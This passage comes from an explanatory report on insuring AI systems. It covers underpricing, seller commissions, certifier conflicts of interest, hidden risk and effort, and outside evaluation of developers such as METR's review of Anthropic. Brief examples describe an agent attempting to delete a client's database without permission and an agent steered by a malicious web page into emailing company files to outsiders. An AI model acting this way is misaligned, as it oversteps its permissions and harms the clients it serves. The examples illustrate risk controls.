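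Rules that limit exposure to a single risk have a similar gap. New York, for example, generally forbids an insurer to expose more than 10% of its surplus capital to any one risk. An insurer with $100 million of surplus capital couldn't sell a $1 billion policy under that rule, but it could take on the same exposure by selling 1,000 policies of $1 million each if the regulator didn't see that one fault might trigger them all.

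Financial strength ratings work when buyers pay attention to them and the agency is strict. In Wu's model, insolvencies fell by 0.14 percentage points when there were no capital rules but customers cared more about ratings. But profits also fell and insurers made riskier investments, so Wu concludes that ratings can't fully replace the rules. In Florida, none of the insurers rated only by the older agencies failed during the study. However, an insurer that expects a poor rating from one agency can go to another. The older agencies also kept the bond insurers at the highest rating until 2008, when the mortgage market was already collapsing.

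Reinsurers are harder to fool than most customers because they share the losses and employ specialists. Magnolia paid far more for reinsurance than it had planned, perhaps because reinsurers took its hurricane risk more seriously than it did. But Harrington and Danzon found evidence that some insurers in the 1980s used reinsurance to hide low prices from regulators. The Florida insurers that failed also came from the group that bought the most reinsurance. A reinsurer helps keep an insurer's prices accurate only if it examines the business closely and has enough capital to care about the outcome.

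Low policy limits are the simplest restraint on underpricing. Suppose the insurer with $100 million of capital instead sells one $50 million policy, with the same 2% chance of a full claim. The expected loss is $1 million a year, but the insurer charges only $0.5 million. Its owners can then expect to lose $0.5 million a year (0.98 × 0.5 − 0.02 × 49.5 = −0.5, in millions of dollars). Because the insurer has enough capital to pay a full claim, its owners bear the whole cost of the low price.

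### Where AI cover could create the problem

Most policies written for AI resemble that last case. Limits are small, and Munich Re, which advertises one of the highest at $50 million, could pay many such claims. Several policies also exclude the failure of a model provider that supplies many clients, so they wouldn't cover a fault like the one in the worked example. These terms leave policyholders with large gaps in cover, but they also mean that the insurer's owners mainly bear the cost of a pricing mistake. Limited liability is therefore a weak reason to distrust the premiums on today's specialist policies. It would become a stronger one if insurers dropped the exclusions to attract customers, because twenty $50 million policies that depend on the same model add up to the same $1 billion.

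The problem is more likely to appear in silent cover, because such cover reaches far more firms and often has no exclusion for a shared model. Suppose an insurer with $500 million of capital has sold 5,000 ordinary liability policies, each with a $1 million limit, and a fifth of the clients use the same model. If the model fails and those 1,000 clients claim an average of $200,000, the insurer owes $200 million. Its owners bear that whole loss, so they have a strong reason to find out how likely it is. If the average claim is above about $500,000, the total exceeds the insurer's capital, and others bear the excess.

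Insurers can understate these losses without setting a false price. An insurer that adds an AI exclusion may lose clients this year, while one that leaves its policy wording unchanged will probably pay nothing extra for several years. Large, well-capitalised companies have the most to lose from waiting, and some of the largest have already asked regulators for permission to exclude AI. If they use those exclusions and weaker companies don't, silent cover could gradually move to the insurers least able to pay the claims, much as hurricane cover did in Florida.

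## How sellers, underwriters and certifiers of AI insurance are paid

An insurance company's owners usually leave pricing to salaried underwriters or to a managing general agent (MGA), and a broker often steers the customer towards a particular quote. All of these people can make money on a policy that loses money for the insurer. Some firms that help to insure AI systems also test and certify them, which gives those firms a second income from the same customers.

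### One premium through the chain

In the earlier pricing example, the policy for the customer-service agent had a premium of $150,000 and an expected loss of $90,000. Suppose the broker and the MGA each keep 15% of the premium, or $22,500. The insurer receives the other $105,000 and passes half of it, along with half of the claims, to a reinsurer. The insurer and the reinsurer then each have $52,500 and expect to pay $45,000 in claims, which leaves each $7,500 for expenses, capital and profit. The percentages are invented and real contracts vary, but brokers and MGAs generally collect their commissions long before anyone knows what the claims will be.

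Now suppose the MGA could sell either 100 of these policies at $150,000 or 200 at $100,000.

| | 100 policies at $150,000 | 200 policies at $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Premiums | $15 million | $20 million |
| Broker's commission | $2.25 million | $3 million |
| MGA's commission | $2.25 million | $3 million |
| Expected claims | $9 million | $18 million |
| Left for insurer and reinsurer | $1.5 million | −$4 million |

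At the lower price, the MGA earns a third more while the insurer and reinsurer expect to lose $4 million. An MGA with no other income does best at whatever price brings in the most premium, regardless of the expected loss. But if the MGA could sell only 140 policies at $100,000, it would earn more by charging $150,000. Commission therefore rewards underpricing when customers are sensitive to price, as they are likely to be when several sellers offer similar cover for a chatbot.

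### Making the seller share the result

Insurers can add a profit commission, an extra payment to the MGA when premiums exceed claims and costs. If claims match expectations, a 20% profit commission would give the MGA another $300,000 on the more expensive policies and nothing on the cheaper ones. The MGA would still earn more from the cheaper policies, $3 million compared with $2.55 million. The profit commission would have to be at least 50% to remove its incentive to underprice.

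Retained risk is more effective. If the MGA takes the same share of profits and losses, about 14% is enough, because the MGA then has to pay part of the $4 million shortfall. An insurer can also hold back the profit commission until several years of claims have come in, or include a clawback clause that lets it recover money already paid.

These remedies work poorly for rare disasters. In the earlier example of a shared model failure, the insurer charged $10 million a year for cover with an expected loss of $20 million, and had nothing to pay in 98 years out of 100. If an MGA sold that cover on the same commissions, the $7 million left over in a year without claims would look like profit. A 20% profit commission would then pay the MGA $1.4 million for selling cover at half the expected loss. Retained risk wouldn't help much either, because retaining 14% of a $1 billion loss would mean paying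 $140 million, far more than most start-ups could afford.

### Bonuses and slow claims

An insurer's own underwriters can face the same temptation as an MGA. Harrington points out that insurers collect premiums up front and pay claims later, which creates a significant risk of fraud and opportunism. A yearly bonus lets individual employees benefit from the delay.

Suppose an underwriter sells liability cover for $10 million in premiums in a year. Commissions and expenses take 35% of the premiums, and the insurer expects claims to take 60%, so it records a profit of $500,000 and pays the underwriter a tenth of that as a bonus, or $50,000. Few claims have arrived by then, so the profit is mostly a forecast, which the underwriter may have helped to make. Harrington and Danzon found that American liability insurers eventually raised their estimates of 1982 claims by an average of 39%. The same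 increase here would turn the $500,000 profit into a loss of $1.84 million. But those revisions took up to five years, and by then the underwriter could have collected several more bonuses or changed employers.

An insurer can defer part of a bonus and base it on how the policies turn out. Withholding money is easier than recovering it from someone who has left, so deferral is probably more reliable than a clawback. The deferral has to be long enough for claims to emerge, so three years would do little for harms that take five years to reach court. Claims-made policies shorten the wait, but lawsuits can still take years to settle.

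Managers can also be too cautious, because they depend on one job while shareholders can spread their money over many companies. Employers are more likely to punish an underwriter for approving a policy that leads to a $50 million claim than for turning down AI business that a rival profits from. The same underwriter might therefore refuse a policy that explicitly covers AI but ignore the AI losses scattered through ordinary policies, where they will emerge slowly and nobody will trace them to a single decision.

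### Who tests the AI systems

AIUC's certification standard for AI agents is called AIUC-1. It has more than 50 requirements, in areas such as security, reliability and data privacy.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser describes who does what in the certification. A company that sells AI agents chooses which one to submit and which auditor to use. AIUC runs the technical tests, while the auditor collects evidence about the company's controls and writes the report. AIUC then issues the certificate and repeats its tests every quarter until the next annual audit. It also accredits the auditors, who include Sensiba, Schellman, BDO and Grant Thornton.

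Schellman says no conflict of interest affects its findings because it acts only as an assessor and never as an adviser. That removes one conflict, but the company being audited still chooses Schellman and can switch to another firm next year. Zeltser notes that audit firms compete for repeat business, and that promises of a "fast and easy" process have already damaged confidence in SOC 2, an older certification of companies' internal controls.

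The insurance is a separate product from the certificate. Companies may buy it after they are certified, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. Insurance Thought Leadership reports that the insurer Beazley issues the policies, so Beazley and any reinsurers would pay most of the claims.

Armilla, a managing general agent (MGA), combines assessment and insurance more closely. Armilla AI's *Protecting AI Pioneers with Affirmative Insurance* names Chaucer, Axis Capital and Convex as its insurers. According to Insurance Journal, Chaucer leads the contract under which Armilla issues liability policies. Every policy includes what FF News describes as independent certification of the client's AI system. Armilla also accepts evidence from outside assessors, and Dawson and Wahl mention ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI.

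Companies buy these assessments partly to help sell their own products. Armilla AI's *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance* describes a client that hesitated to adopt a developer's contract-review tool. The developer bought an Armilla warranty that the tool met certain accuracy benchmarks, and the sale went through faster. Customers with that motive want to pass, so an assessor that fails too many of them will lose business.

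### What a financial stake changes

AIUC's founders answer that AIUC would directly bear the cost of claims on the agents it certifies, so it has a reason to test them honestly. Weil (2026) gives the fullest version of this argument in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Weil is a law professor who co-wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy* with AIUC's staff. Several legislative proposals would have AI developers hire licensed private organisations to certify their safety. Weil expects developers to choose the most lenient certifier, and proposes that they carry liability insurance instead. An insurer that was too lenient would then have to pay for the harm. If it hired outside experts to test a developer's systems, they would answer to a company that loses money when they are wrong.

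A certifier's incentive to turn away unsafe clients depends on its share of the losses. Suppose a certifier earns $50,000 a year from a client, in fees and commission, and bears 10% of the claims. It would do better to turn away an unsafe client only if the client's expected claims exceeded $500,000 a year. An insurer that received $105,000 a year and paid all the claims would want to refuse the same client once expected claims passed $105,000. A certifier may also care about its reputation and about keeping its insurer's support, but ordinary auditors have these concerns too.

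If a certified company doesn't buy the insurance, no insurer has money at risk on its certificate. AIUC's argument is therefore strongest for clients that buy both the certificate and the insurance. Armilla's certificates come with a policy, so at least one insurer always has money at risk, although Armilla's own share of that risk depends on its contract with the insurer.

Even an insurer that bears all the losses may have reasons not to look closely at a client's risks. Joerg Proeve, the consultant who doubts that sellers' tests are independent, used to work at an MGA for cyber insurance. He told Insurance Thought Leadership that if the insurer's own scan found a weakness in a client's network and the insurer didn't act, the client could later bring a claim against the insurer, so it was "better not to know".

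An insurer may also find it cheaper to investigate a client after a loss than before one. Shostack + Friends Blog's *AI Insurance Won't Save You* describes cyber insurers asking vague questions, checking the answers only after a client makes a claim, and then refusing to pay because an answer was wrong. It predicts that no buyer of AI insurance will ever receive a payout. That is surely an exaggeration, since an insurer that never paid would struggle to keep its customers. But every claim an insurer can reject in this way reduces what it loses by misjudging a client, and so weakens its incentive to assess clients accurately.

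### Evidence from credit ratings and pollution audits

The companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of this arrangement. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at one rating agency. The team that monitored CDOs after their sale judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with the issuers, and the gap between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

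Duflo and colleagues went further and changed how assessors were paid. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat had required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The state could ban auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors apparently weren't taking all the measurements.

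The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them to follow new rules for two years:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- **Fixed pay.** A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- **Repeat measurements.** Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to check a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
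- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal standard. The new rules cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once were more truthful under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest firms. The factories responded by reducing their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts.

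The trial tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own, but they argue that the changes depended on each other. For example, repeat measurements alone would do little if auditors could still win clients through a reputation for leniency.

Making a certifier of AI agents pay part of the claims resembles the Gujarat bonus for accuracy, but companies can still choose their assessor, whereas Gujarat assigned auditors at random. Feedback is also much slower. Half of the repeat measurements in Gujarat took place within ten days of the audit, but a claim against an AI agent may come years after its certificate, and a very rare failure may never lead to a claim. AIUC's quarterly tests are quicker, but AIUC is then checking agents it has already approved, unlike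 the colleges in Gujarat, which checked other people's work.

Pollution is also easier to measure than the safety of an AI agent, and the researchers caution that their results may not carry over to other industries. Still, the old system in Gujarat failed despite penalties for lying, which is reason to doubt that the threat of losing accreditation would be enough to keep AI auditors honest. Proeve wants an independent body between AI insurers and their clients, similar to a credit rating agency between lenders and borrowers. The research on ratings suggests that such a body would also need a source of income other than the companies it assesses.

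### Tests that insurers pay for

Fire insurers supported the creation of Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894, when they were paying for fires caused by electricity, then a new hazard. Today manufacturers pay UL to test their products, much as AI companies pay for certification. Weil thinks the system still works because people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn, so they look for a mark they trust, and manufacturers need tests that earn that trust. AI buyers have less reason to insist on rigorous tests when the likely victims are strangers, such as a company hacked by a runaway agent.

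Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which rates, among other things, how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. Pedestrians have no say in which cars other people buy, but a driver's insurer may have to pay for a pedestrian's injuries, so insurers want to know which cars are dangerous. Carmakers don't fund the ratings and can't take their business to a more lenient rater. Weil offers this as an illustration and doesn't measure how accurate the ratings are, but the arrangement avoids the main conflict of interest that corrupted the audits in Gujarat.

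Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers set up a similar body for AI. Sharing the cost would also solve a problem identified by the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz and described by Trout. If one insurer pays to make its clients safer, a rival that spent nothing can offer those clients a lower premium. A joint institute seems best suited to testing the few foundation models that thousands of policyholders share. It could hardly test every company's customised agent, so insurers would probably still depend on private assessors for those.

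### Selling AI insurance by raising the alarm

Firms that sell AI insurance also gain when buyers fear AI. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported on AIUC's warning that insurers had barely priced their exposure to AI. Some people in the industry called such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani replied that liability worries had held back large companies' use of AI, and that businesses can't adopt it unless they know someone has "quantified and managed" the risk.

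Critics are right that companies in the AI insurance business have an incentive to emphasise the need for cover. AIUC's report describes an AI catastrophe that costs the economy trillions of dollars, and a reader who finds that plausible is more likely to want insurance. Armilla AI tells potential customers that nine in ten of the 600 corporate insurance buyers in a Geneva Association survey signalled a need for dedicated generative AI cover. Respondents could say they needed cover without having to buy it, so the survey is weak evidence of what they would pay.

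But an incentive to exaggerate the risk doesn't prove that a company does so. The same AIUC report estimated that AI incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80% in two years, which AIUC would have been unlikely to publish if its only aim were to frighten people. Large insurers with no AI policies to sell have also been asking regulators for permission to exclude AI from coverage, and they would have little reason to do so if they thought the risk was trivial.

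Dattani's reply also shows that sellers benefit when businesses believe that AI is dangerous without insurance but safe enough to use once somebody has tested and insured it. A seller might therefore exaggerate the dangers of AI in general while being too generous to the client that is paying for a certificate. This is a reason to be more sceptical of a seller's alarming public warnings and its reassuring certificates.

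Fear can also raise premiums if buyers have few sellers to choose from. In the pool of 10,000 firms that each face an expected loss of $10,000, the premium was $15,000. If alarming publicity allowed insurers to charge $20,000, the loading would double while the risk stayed the same. New competitors would eventually bring the price down, but until then the higher premium would mislead anyone who took it as a sign that AI had become less safe.

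### Whether insurers want more risk

Avraham and Porat (2023), in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, argue that insurers as a group may prefer a more dangerous world. Each insurer wants its own clients to have fewer accidents this year, because it pays for those accidents, but nobody would buy insurance in a world without accidents. Avraham and Porat think that if insurers could choose the level of risk, they would set it somewhat higher than is good for society. They wouldn't set it as high as possible, because some customers would give up the dangerous activity or stop buying cover, and because insurers fear huge losses that strike many clients at once.

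In the same pool, insurers collect a loading of $50 million a year on top of expected claims. If the chance of a loss doubled and the loading rose in proportion, the loading would be $100 million. A single insurer couldn't bring this about, so the argument requires insurers to act together. Avraham and Porat think American insurers can, because federal law largely exempts them from antitrust rules and they have close ties to their regulators. They cite a study of 271 state insurance commissioners, of whom 38% later worked in the industry.

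Kidnap insurance is one of Avraham and Porat's main examples. Insurers pay ransoms, the ransoms encourage more kidnappings, and the kidnappings increase demand for insurance. Italy recorded 653 kidnappings between 1969 and 1991, or about 30 a year. It banned ransom payments in 1991 and recorded 38 kidnappings over the next seven years, or about 5 a year. Avraham and Porat acknowledge that this fall doesn't prove insurance was the cause. They see the same cycle in cyber insurance, where insurers' payments help to finance further ransomware attacks.

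Avraham and Porat also suspect insurers of resisting self-driving cars, which could prevent most fatal accidents and shrink the car insurance market by an estimated 60% by 2050. Their evidence includes quotes of up to $10,000 a year to insure a Tesla, compared with about $4,000 for other luxury cars. This is weak evidence of resistance, because a Tesla may cost more to repair, and an insurer that overcharged would lose the customer to a rival. They say they don't mean to judge whether insurers raise risks on purpose.

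Avraham and Porat's argument depends on some barrier to competition. Legal Planet's *The Economics of Insurance in the Face of Climate Change* (2013) points out that if insurers can freely enter and leave a market, premiums rise only enough to cover the extra claims when risk rises. Expected profits, beyond a normal return on capital, are then zero whether the risk is high or low, so insurers have no reason to prefer either. The market for specialist AI cover may have a barrier to competition for now, since it has few sellers.

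Abraham and Schwarcz had already offered a less sinister explanation for why insurers often do little to prevent losses. Prevention costs money, rivals can win the safer clients, and a client that becomes safe enough may stop buying insurance. Schwarcz has since applied similar reasoning to climate change. In August 2023, only 14 of 102 home insurers in California offered discounts to owners who protected their property against wildfire. *Collective Coverage* (Schwarcz 2026) attributes insurers' poor record mainly to the way they sell cover. For example, policies last only a year and cover individual households, while measures such as controlled burns protect a whole community.

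The two explanations differ on how an insurer with no competitors would behave. Avraham and Porat's account implies that it would be the least interested in safety, because it can act on the industry's common interest without anyone's cooperation. Abraham and Schwarcz's account implies that it would do more to prevent losses, because no rival can take the benefit. Trout cites studies in which monopoly insurers spent more on prevention, and gives the example of American Nuclear Insurers, which employs its own engineers to inspect power plants.

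These cases support Abraham and Schwarcz, but they are an imperfect test. One of the studies concerns a public monopoly in Swiss housing insurance, which has no shareholders. American Nuclear Insurers sells cover that the law requires, so it can make its customers safer without losing them, whereas most buyers of AI insurance can cancel.

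## What AI developers know that insurers do not

American Nuclear Insurers can send its engineers into the plants it covers, and a reactor changes little from one year to the next. An AI developer's riskiest system may be a model that nobody outside the company has heard of. A developer usually knows about several things that its insurer can't see:

- Models it has trained but not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three that Anthropic finished between July and October 2026 and was already using in its own research.
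- Internal test results, including the bad ones. Developers choose which to publish.
- Near misses, such as an agent that tried to delete a client's database and lacked the permission to do it. These leave a line in a log and no claim.
- Safeguard failures, such as how often a filter lets a dangerous request through.
- Planned changes, such as moving customers to a new model next month or letting an agent make payments without approval.

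Firms that use AI but don't develop it also know things their insurers do not, though on a smaller scale. For example, a bank knows how often its staff overrule its chatbot and whether anyone reads the alerts.

Some of this information is about how dangerous the client already is when it buys the policy. This hidden risk leads to adverse selection. The rest is about how much care the client takes afterwards, and this hidden effort leads to moral hazard. Claims records alone can't separate the two. If firms with generous cover have more accidents, riskier firms may have bought more cover, or the cover may have made firms careless. An audit before the sale helps with adverse selection but does little about moral hazard.

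### How hidden risk drives out careful firms

Suppose half of all developers are careful, with an expected loss of $1 million a year, and half are careless, with an expected loss of $5 million. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge everyone $3 million, ignoring loadings. If careful firms will pay at most $2 million, they leave. Only careless firms remain, and the premium rises to $5 million. The careful firms end up uninsured, although they would have paid up to twice their expected loss.

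A reliable audit costing $0.2 million solves this. Careful firms take it, pass, and buy cover for $1.2 million.

An imperfect audit can still work. If it wrongly passes a share *e* of the careless firms, the average expected loss among firms that pass is (1 + 5*e*)/(1 + *e*) million dollars. At *e* = 10%, this loss is $1.36 million, and adding the cost of the audit brings the premium to $1.56 million. The premium reaches $2 million at *e* = 25%. Above that rate, careful firms leave again, so an auditor who is lenient with paying clients can undo the benefit.

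George Akerlof described the general problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using second-hand cars. In his model, put into dollars, owners' valuations of their cars are spread evenly from $0 to $2,000, and buyers value each car 50% more than its owner does, so every car should be sold. But at a price *p*, owners offer only the cars they value at less than *p*. Those cars are worth an average of *p*/2 to their owners and 0.75*p* to buyers, so buyers won't pay *p*, and no cars are sold at any price. Akerlof thought this might explain why Americans over 65 struggled to buy medical insurance at any premium.

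Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz found in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (1976) that insurers can sometimes sort customers by risk without an audit. They can offer one policy that covers the whole loss at a high price and another that covers part of it at a much lower rate. Risky buyers choose full cover because they expect to need it, and safe buyers choose the partial policy.

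Sorting buyers this way hurts the safe ones. Suppose the loss in the example is always $50 million, with a 2% chance for careful firms and 10% for careless ones. Suppose also that both kinds dislike risk equally, with an exponential utility function that makes a careful firm willing to pay up to $2 million for full cover. Careful firms can then buy only about $18 million of cover, for about $370,000, because if insurers sold any more at that rate, careless firms would drop their policies that cost $5 million and buy it too. With about $32 million of the loss uninsured, a careful firm finds the partial policy only as good as full cover at $1.34 million, so it would prefer the audited policy at $1.2 million.

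Rothschild and Stiglitz also showed that a single policy for everyone can't last in a competitive market, because a rival can always attract the safer customers by offering slightly less cover at a lower price. When risky buyers are scarce, there may be no stable set of policies.

### When cautious firms buy more cover

Sometimes the safest customers are the most eager to buy insurance. Amy Finkelstein and Kathleen McGarry (2006) studied long-term care insurance in the United States and found that people who privately expected to need a nursing home were more likely to buy a policy, as Akerlof would predict. Cautious people, such as those who took more preventive health measures, were also more likely to buy one, but they were less likely to enter a nursing home. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so people with insurance used nursing homes no more than people without it.

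The same could easily happen with AI. A developer that worries about lawsuits may both test its models thoroughly and buy a lot of insurance. A start-up with few assets may do neither, because it has little to lose if a large judgment bankrupts it.

Suppose that careful firms would pay $2 million for cover and careless ones would pay no more than $0.8 million. Insurers can then sell to only the careful firms for $1 million, and the market works smoothly. But that premium understates the average developer's risk by a factor of three, since the average expected loss is still $3 million. In the original example, the $5 million premium overstates the average risk because it reflects only the careless firms. We don't know which example is closer to the AI market, and insurers would need claims from many policies to find out.

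### Hidden effort

Suppose a firm has a 3% chance of losing $50 million. For $0.2 million a year, it could hire people to review its agents' logs, which would cut the chance to 2% and the expected loss by $0.5 million. The firm would hire them if it were uninsured, but if it were fully insured and its insurer couldn't see whether it had reviewers, it would save the money.

A deductible restores some of the firm's incentive. The reviewers reduce the chance of paying the deductible by one percentage point, so they are worth $0.2 million to the firm once the deductible reaches $20 million, which is 40% of the loss it wanted to insure. If the insurer could verify that the reviewers were doing their job, it could instead sell full cover and take more than $0.2 million off the premium.

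Trout points out that the size of the moral hazard depends mainly on the policy limit. On that view, moral hazard should be slight at frontier developers for now, since a $50 million policy can hardly make Anthropic careless when it has $131 billion on hand. Hidden risk is the more serious problem at these developers, but that would change if insurers offered limits in the billions, as the industry hopes to do by 2030.

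### Questionnaires and false answers

Insurers mostly learn about clients by asking them, and the answers can be unreliable, as in Proeve's example of multi-factor authentication. Schwarcz and Wolff explain in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that cyber insurers who can't measure security set prices by revenue and industry instead, so a company that spends more on security often gets little or no discount.

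Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers ask better questions, such as whether an agent recommends actions or carries them out, how much a person supervises it, and who is responsible for its risks. They also suggest checking whether the person responsible can explain basic precautions such as the "rule of two". Under this rule, an agent may do at most two of three things: read untrusted material, see private data, and communicate with outsiders or make important changes. An agent that can do all three could read a malicious web page and email the company's files to outsiders.

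Clients can also give false answers. International Control Services, an Illinois electronics manufacturer, told Travelers that it used multi-factor authentication to protect its systems. After a ransomware attack in May 2022, Travelers concluded that the company had used it only on its firewall. Travelers sued in July to rescind the policy (cancel it as if it had never existed), and the company agreed in August.

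The threat of rescission gives clients a good reason to answer an insurer's questions accurately, but it does much less to bring out facts the insurer never asked for. In most American states a client doesn't generally have to volunteer them, so a developer that keeps quiet about an unreleased model may have done nothing wrong. English law is stricter. The Insurance Act 2015 requires a business to disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to prompt the insurer to ask. Even an honest answer given in January can be out of date by March if the developer has since given its agents new permissions.

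### Audits and usage data

Insurers can instead test a client's system, but how much a test reveals depends on the access the client allows. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers charge noticeably lower premiums to clients who allow deeper access. In theory, this could reveal most of what developers keep private, because the safest firms would open up first to get the discount, and insurers would then grow more suspicious of the rest.

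That reasoning fails if safe firms also have reasons to keep secrets. If a frontier developer refuses to show its test results, an insurer can't tell whether it is because they are alarming or because they would help a competitor.

Insurers also have trouble insisting on thorough checks. Schwarcz and Wolff, who expect brokers and clients to press for light checks on AI, report that many cyber insurers still rely on questionnaires for fear of annoying clients. Certified assessors are also scarce. By one estimate that Trout and colleagues cite, more than 500 firms in the UK sell AI assurance services, but few if any hold certification from the national accreditation body.

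Usage data would be less trouble for the client. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers get it from cloud companies and model providers. Insurers could then see which model a client runs, whether its content filter is on, how often the provider blocks its requests, and which tools its agents use. A change in the mix of outputs might show that a customer-support agent had started giving financial advice. This could work well for the many firms that build on other companies' models, but not for model providers such as OpenAI or Anthropic, since nobody upstream of them holds their data.

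The best evidence on what monitoring achieves comes from car insurance. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman, 2021) studies a large American insurer that offered customers a possible discount if they let it track their driving for a short period. Safer drivers were more likely to accept, so the offer revealed some hidden risk. Those who accepted became 30% safer while they were monitored, so monitoring also changed hidden effort. According to the paper's model of the market, the programme substantially increased profits and welfare.

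But many drivers disliked being tracked, and the insurer had to offer large discounts to persuade them. Their reluctance also kept the market for unmonitored drivers from unravelling, because many safe drivers stayed in it. In the model, making the insurer publish its tracking data led to less monitoring and left customers worse off, since the insurer had less reason to pay for data that its rivals could use. Plans to pool data on AI could have a similar effect, although pooled records of claims and incidents differ from one insurer's monitoring of its own clients.

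AI companies have more to keep private than drivers do, because their logs contain customers' conversations and the companies' own trade secrets. The 30% figure also applies only while drivers knew they were being observed, which suggests that the effect of an annual audit could be short-lived.

Evidence from business insurance is harder to interpret. Trout and colleagues cite a survey of German businesses in which insured firms' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. They credit insurers' security requirements and advice for part of the difference. That may be right, but insurers also turn away firms with poor security, which would produce a gap even if the requirements and advice had no effect.

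### How well underwriters know their AI clients

The two surveys mentioned earlier are hard to compare. The Lloyd's survey asked respondents, 94% of whom were underwriters, for a view of their many clients, and nearly half thought those clients managed AI risk adequately. The survey by the consultancy Deloitte asked businesses about themselves, and only one in five reported mature governance of agents.

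"Adequate" is also a weaker standard than "mature", and a firm can manage a simple chatbot adequately without any plan for agents. Lloyd's clients are not typical businesses either. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that underwriters may have screened out the worst risks, but doubt that this explains the whole gap.

The surveys are weak evidence that underwriters' confidence is misplaced, because nobody has yet asked underwriters about particular clients and then audited those same clients. The information insurers are known to lack is a better reason for concern.

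### What METR saw inside Anthropic

METR, a California nonprofit that tests frontier models, recently showed how much an outsider can learn with a developer's cooperation. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, it investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It measured the pace of progress rather than the chance of a claim, and it wasn't working for an insurer. But the pace of progress matters to insurers because a policy usually lasts a year, and they need some idea of how much the client's models will change in that time.

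Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access. According to METR's summary, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, this included test scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency, computing budgets, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. METR did not try out the unreleased models itself, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

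Anthropic had published its own assessment in August. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

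Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to a threshold for accelerated progress. The wording of the company's public report was defensible, but it left out how close the judgment about that threshold was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. An underwriter who had read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

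The public still can't see why METR reached its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its overall judgment and point out where a redaction mattered. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that publishing the details would give rivals a roadmap and increase the danger METR was worried about.

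Anthropic has a fair reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but that reason is weaker when the reader can keep the evidence confidential. Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for the full report, and the company declined. Byrne (2026) asked again for a copy in confidence by December 11 in a letter of December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*.

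An insurer might get more evidence from developers than Byrne did, because it can offer coverage in return and can set a price without publishing what it learns. But a developer that can pay most claims itself doesn't need a $50 million policy badly enough to open its files for one. It might also worry about showing them to an insurer that covers its competitors.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a separate arrangement, which Anthropic announced in mid-October 2026 while the investigation was still under way. It gives six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions. Other evaluators start with less access, and those on the lowest of three tiers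 carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish.

Even METR's employees can't see customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. For an insurer, missing the legally privileged information may matter most.

### Why lawyers keep incident findings private

When something goes wrong, a company often calls a lawyer first. If the lawyer hires the investigators, American law may let the company withhold their findings from anyone who later sues, but this protection is uncertain. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on its 2019 data breach, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report even if it had not expected a lawsuit. A cautious lawyer may therefore decide that it is safest not to have a report written.

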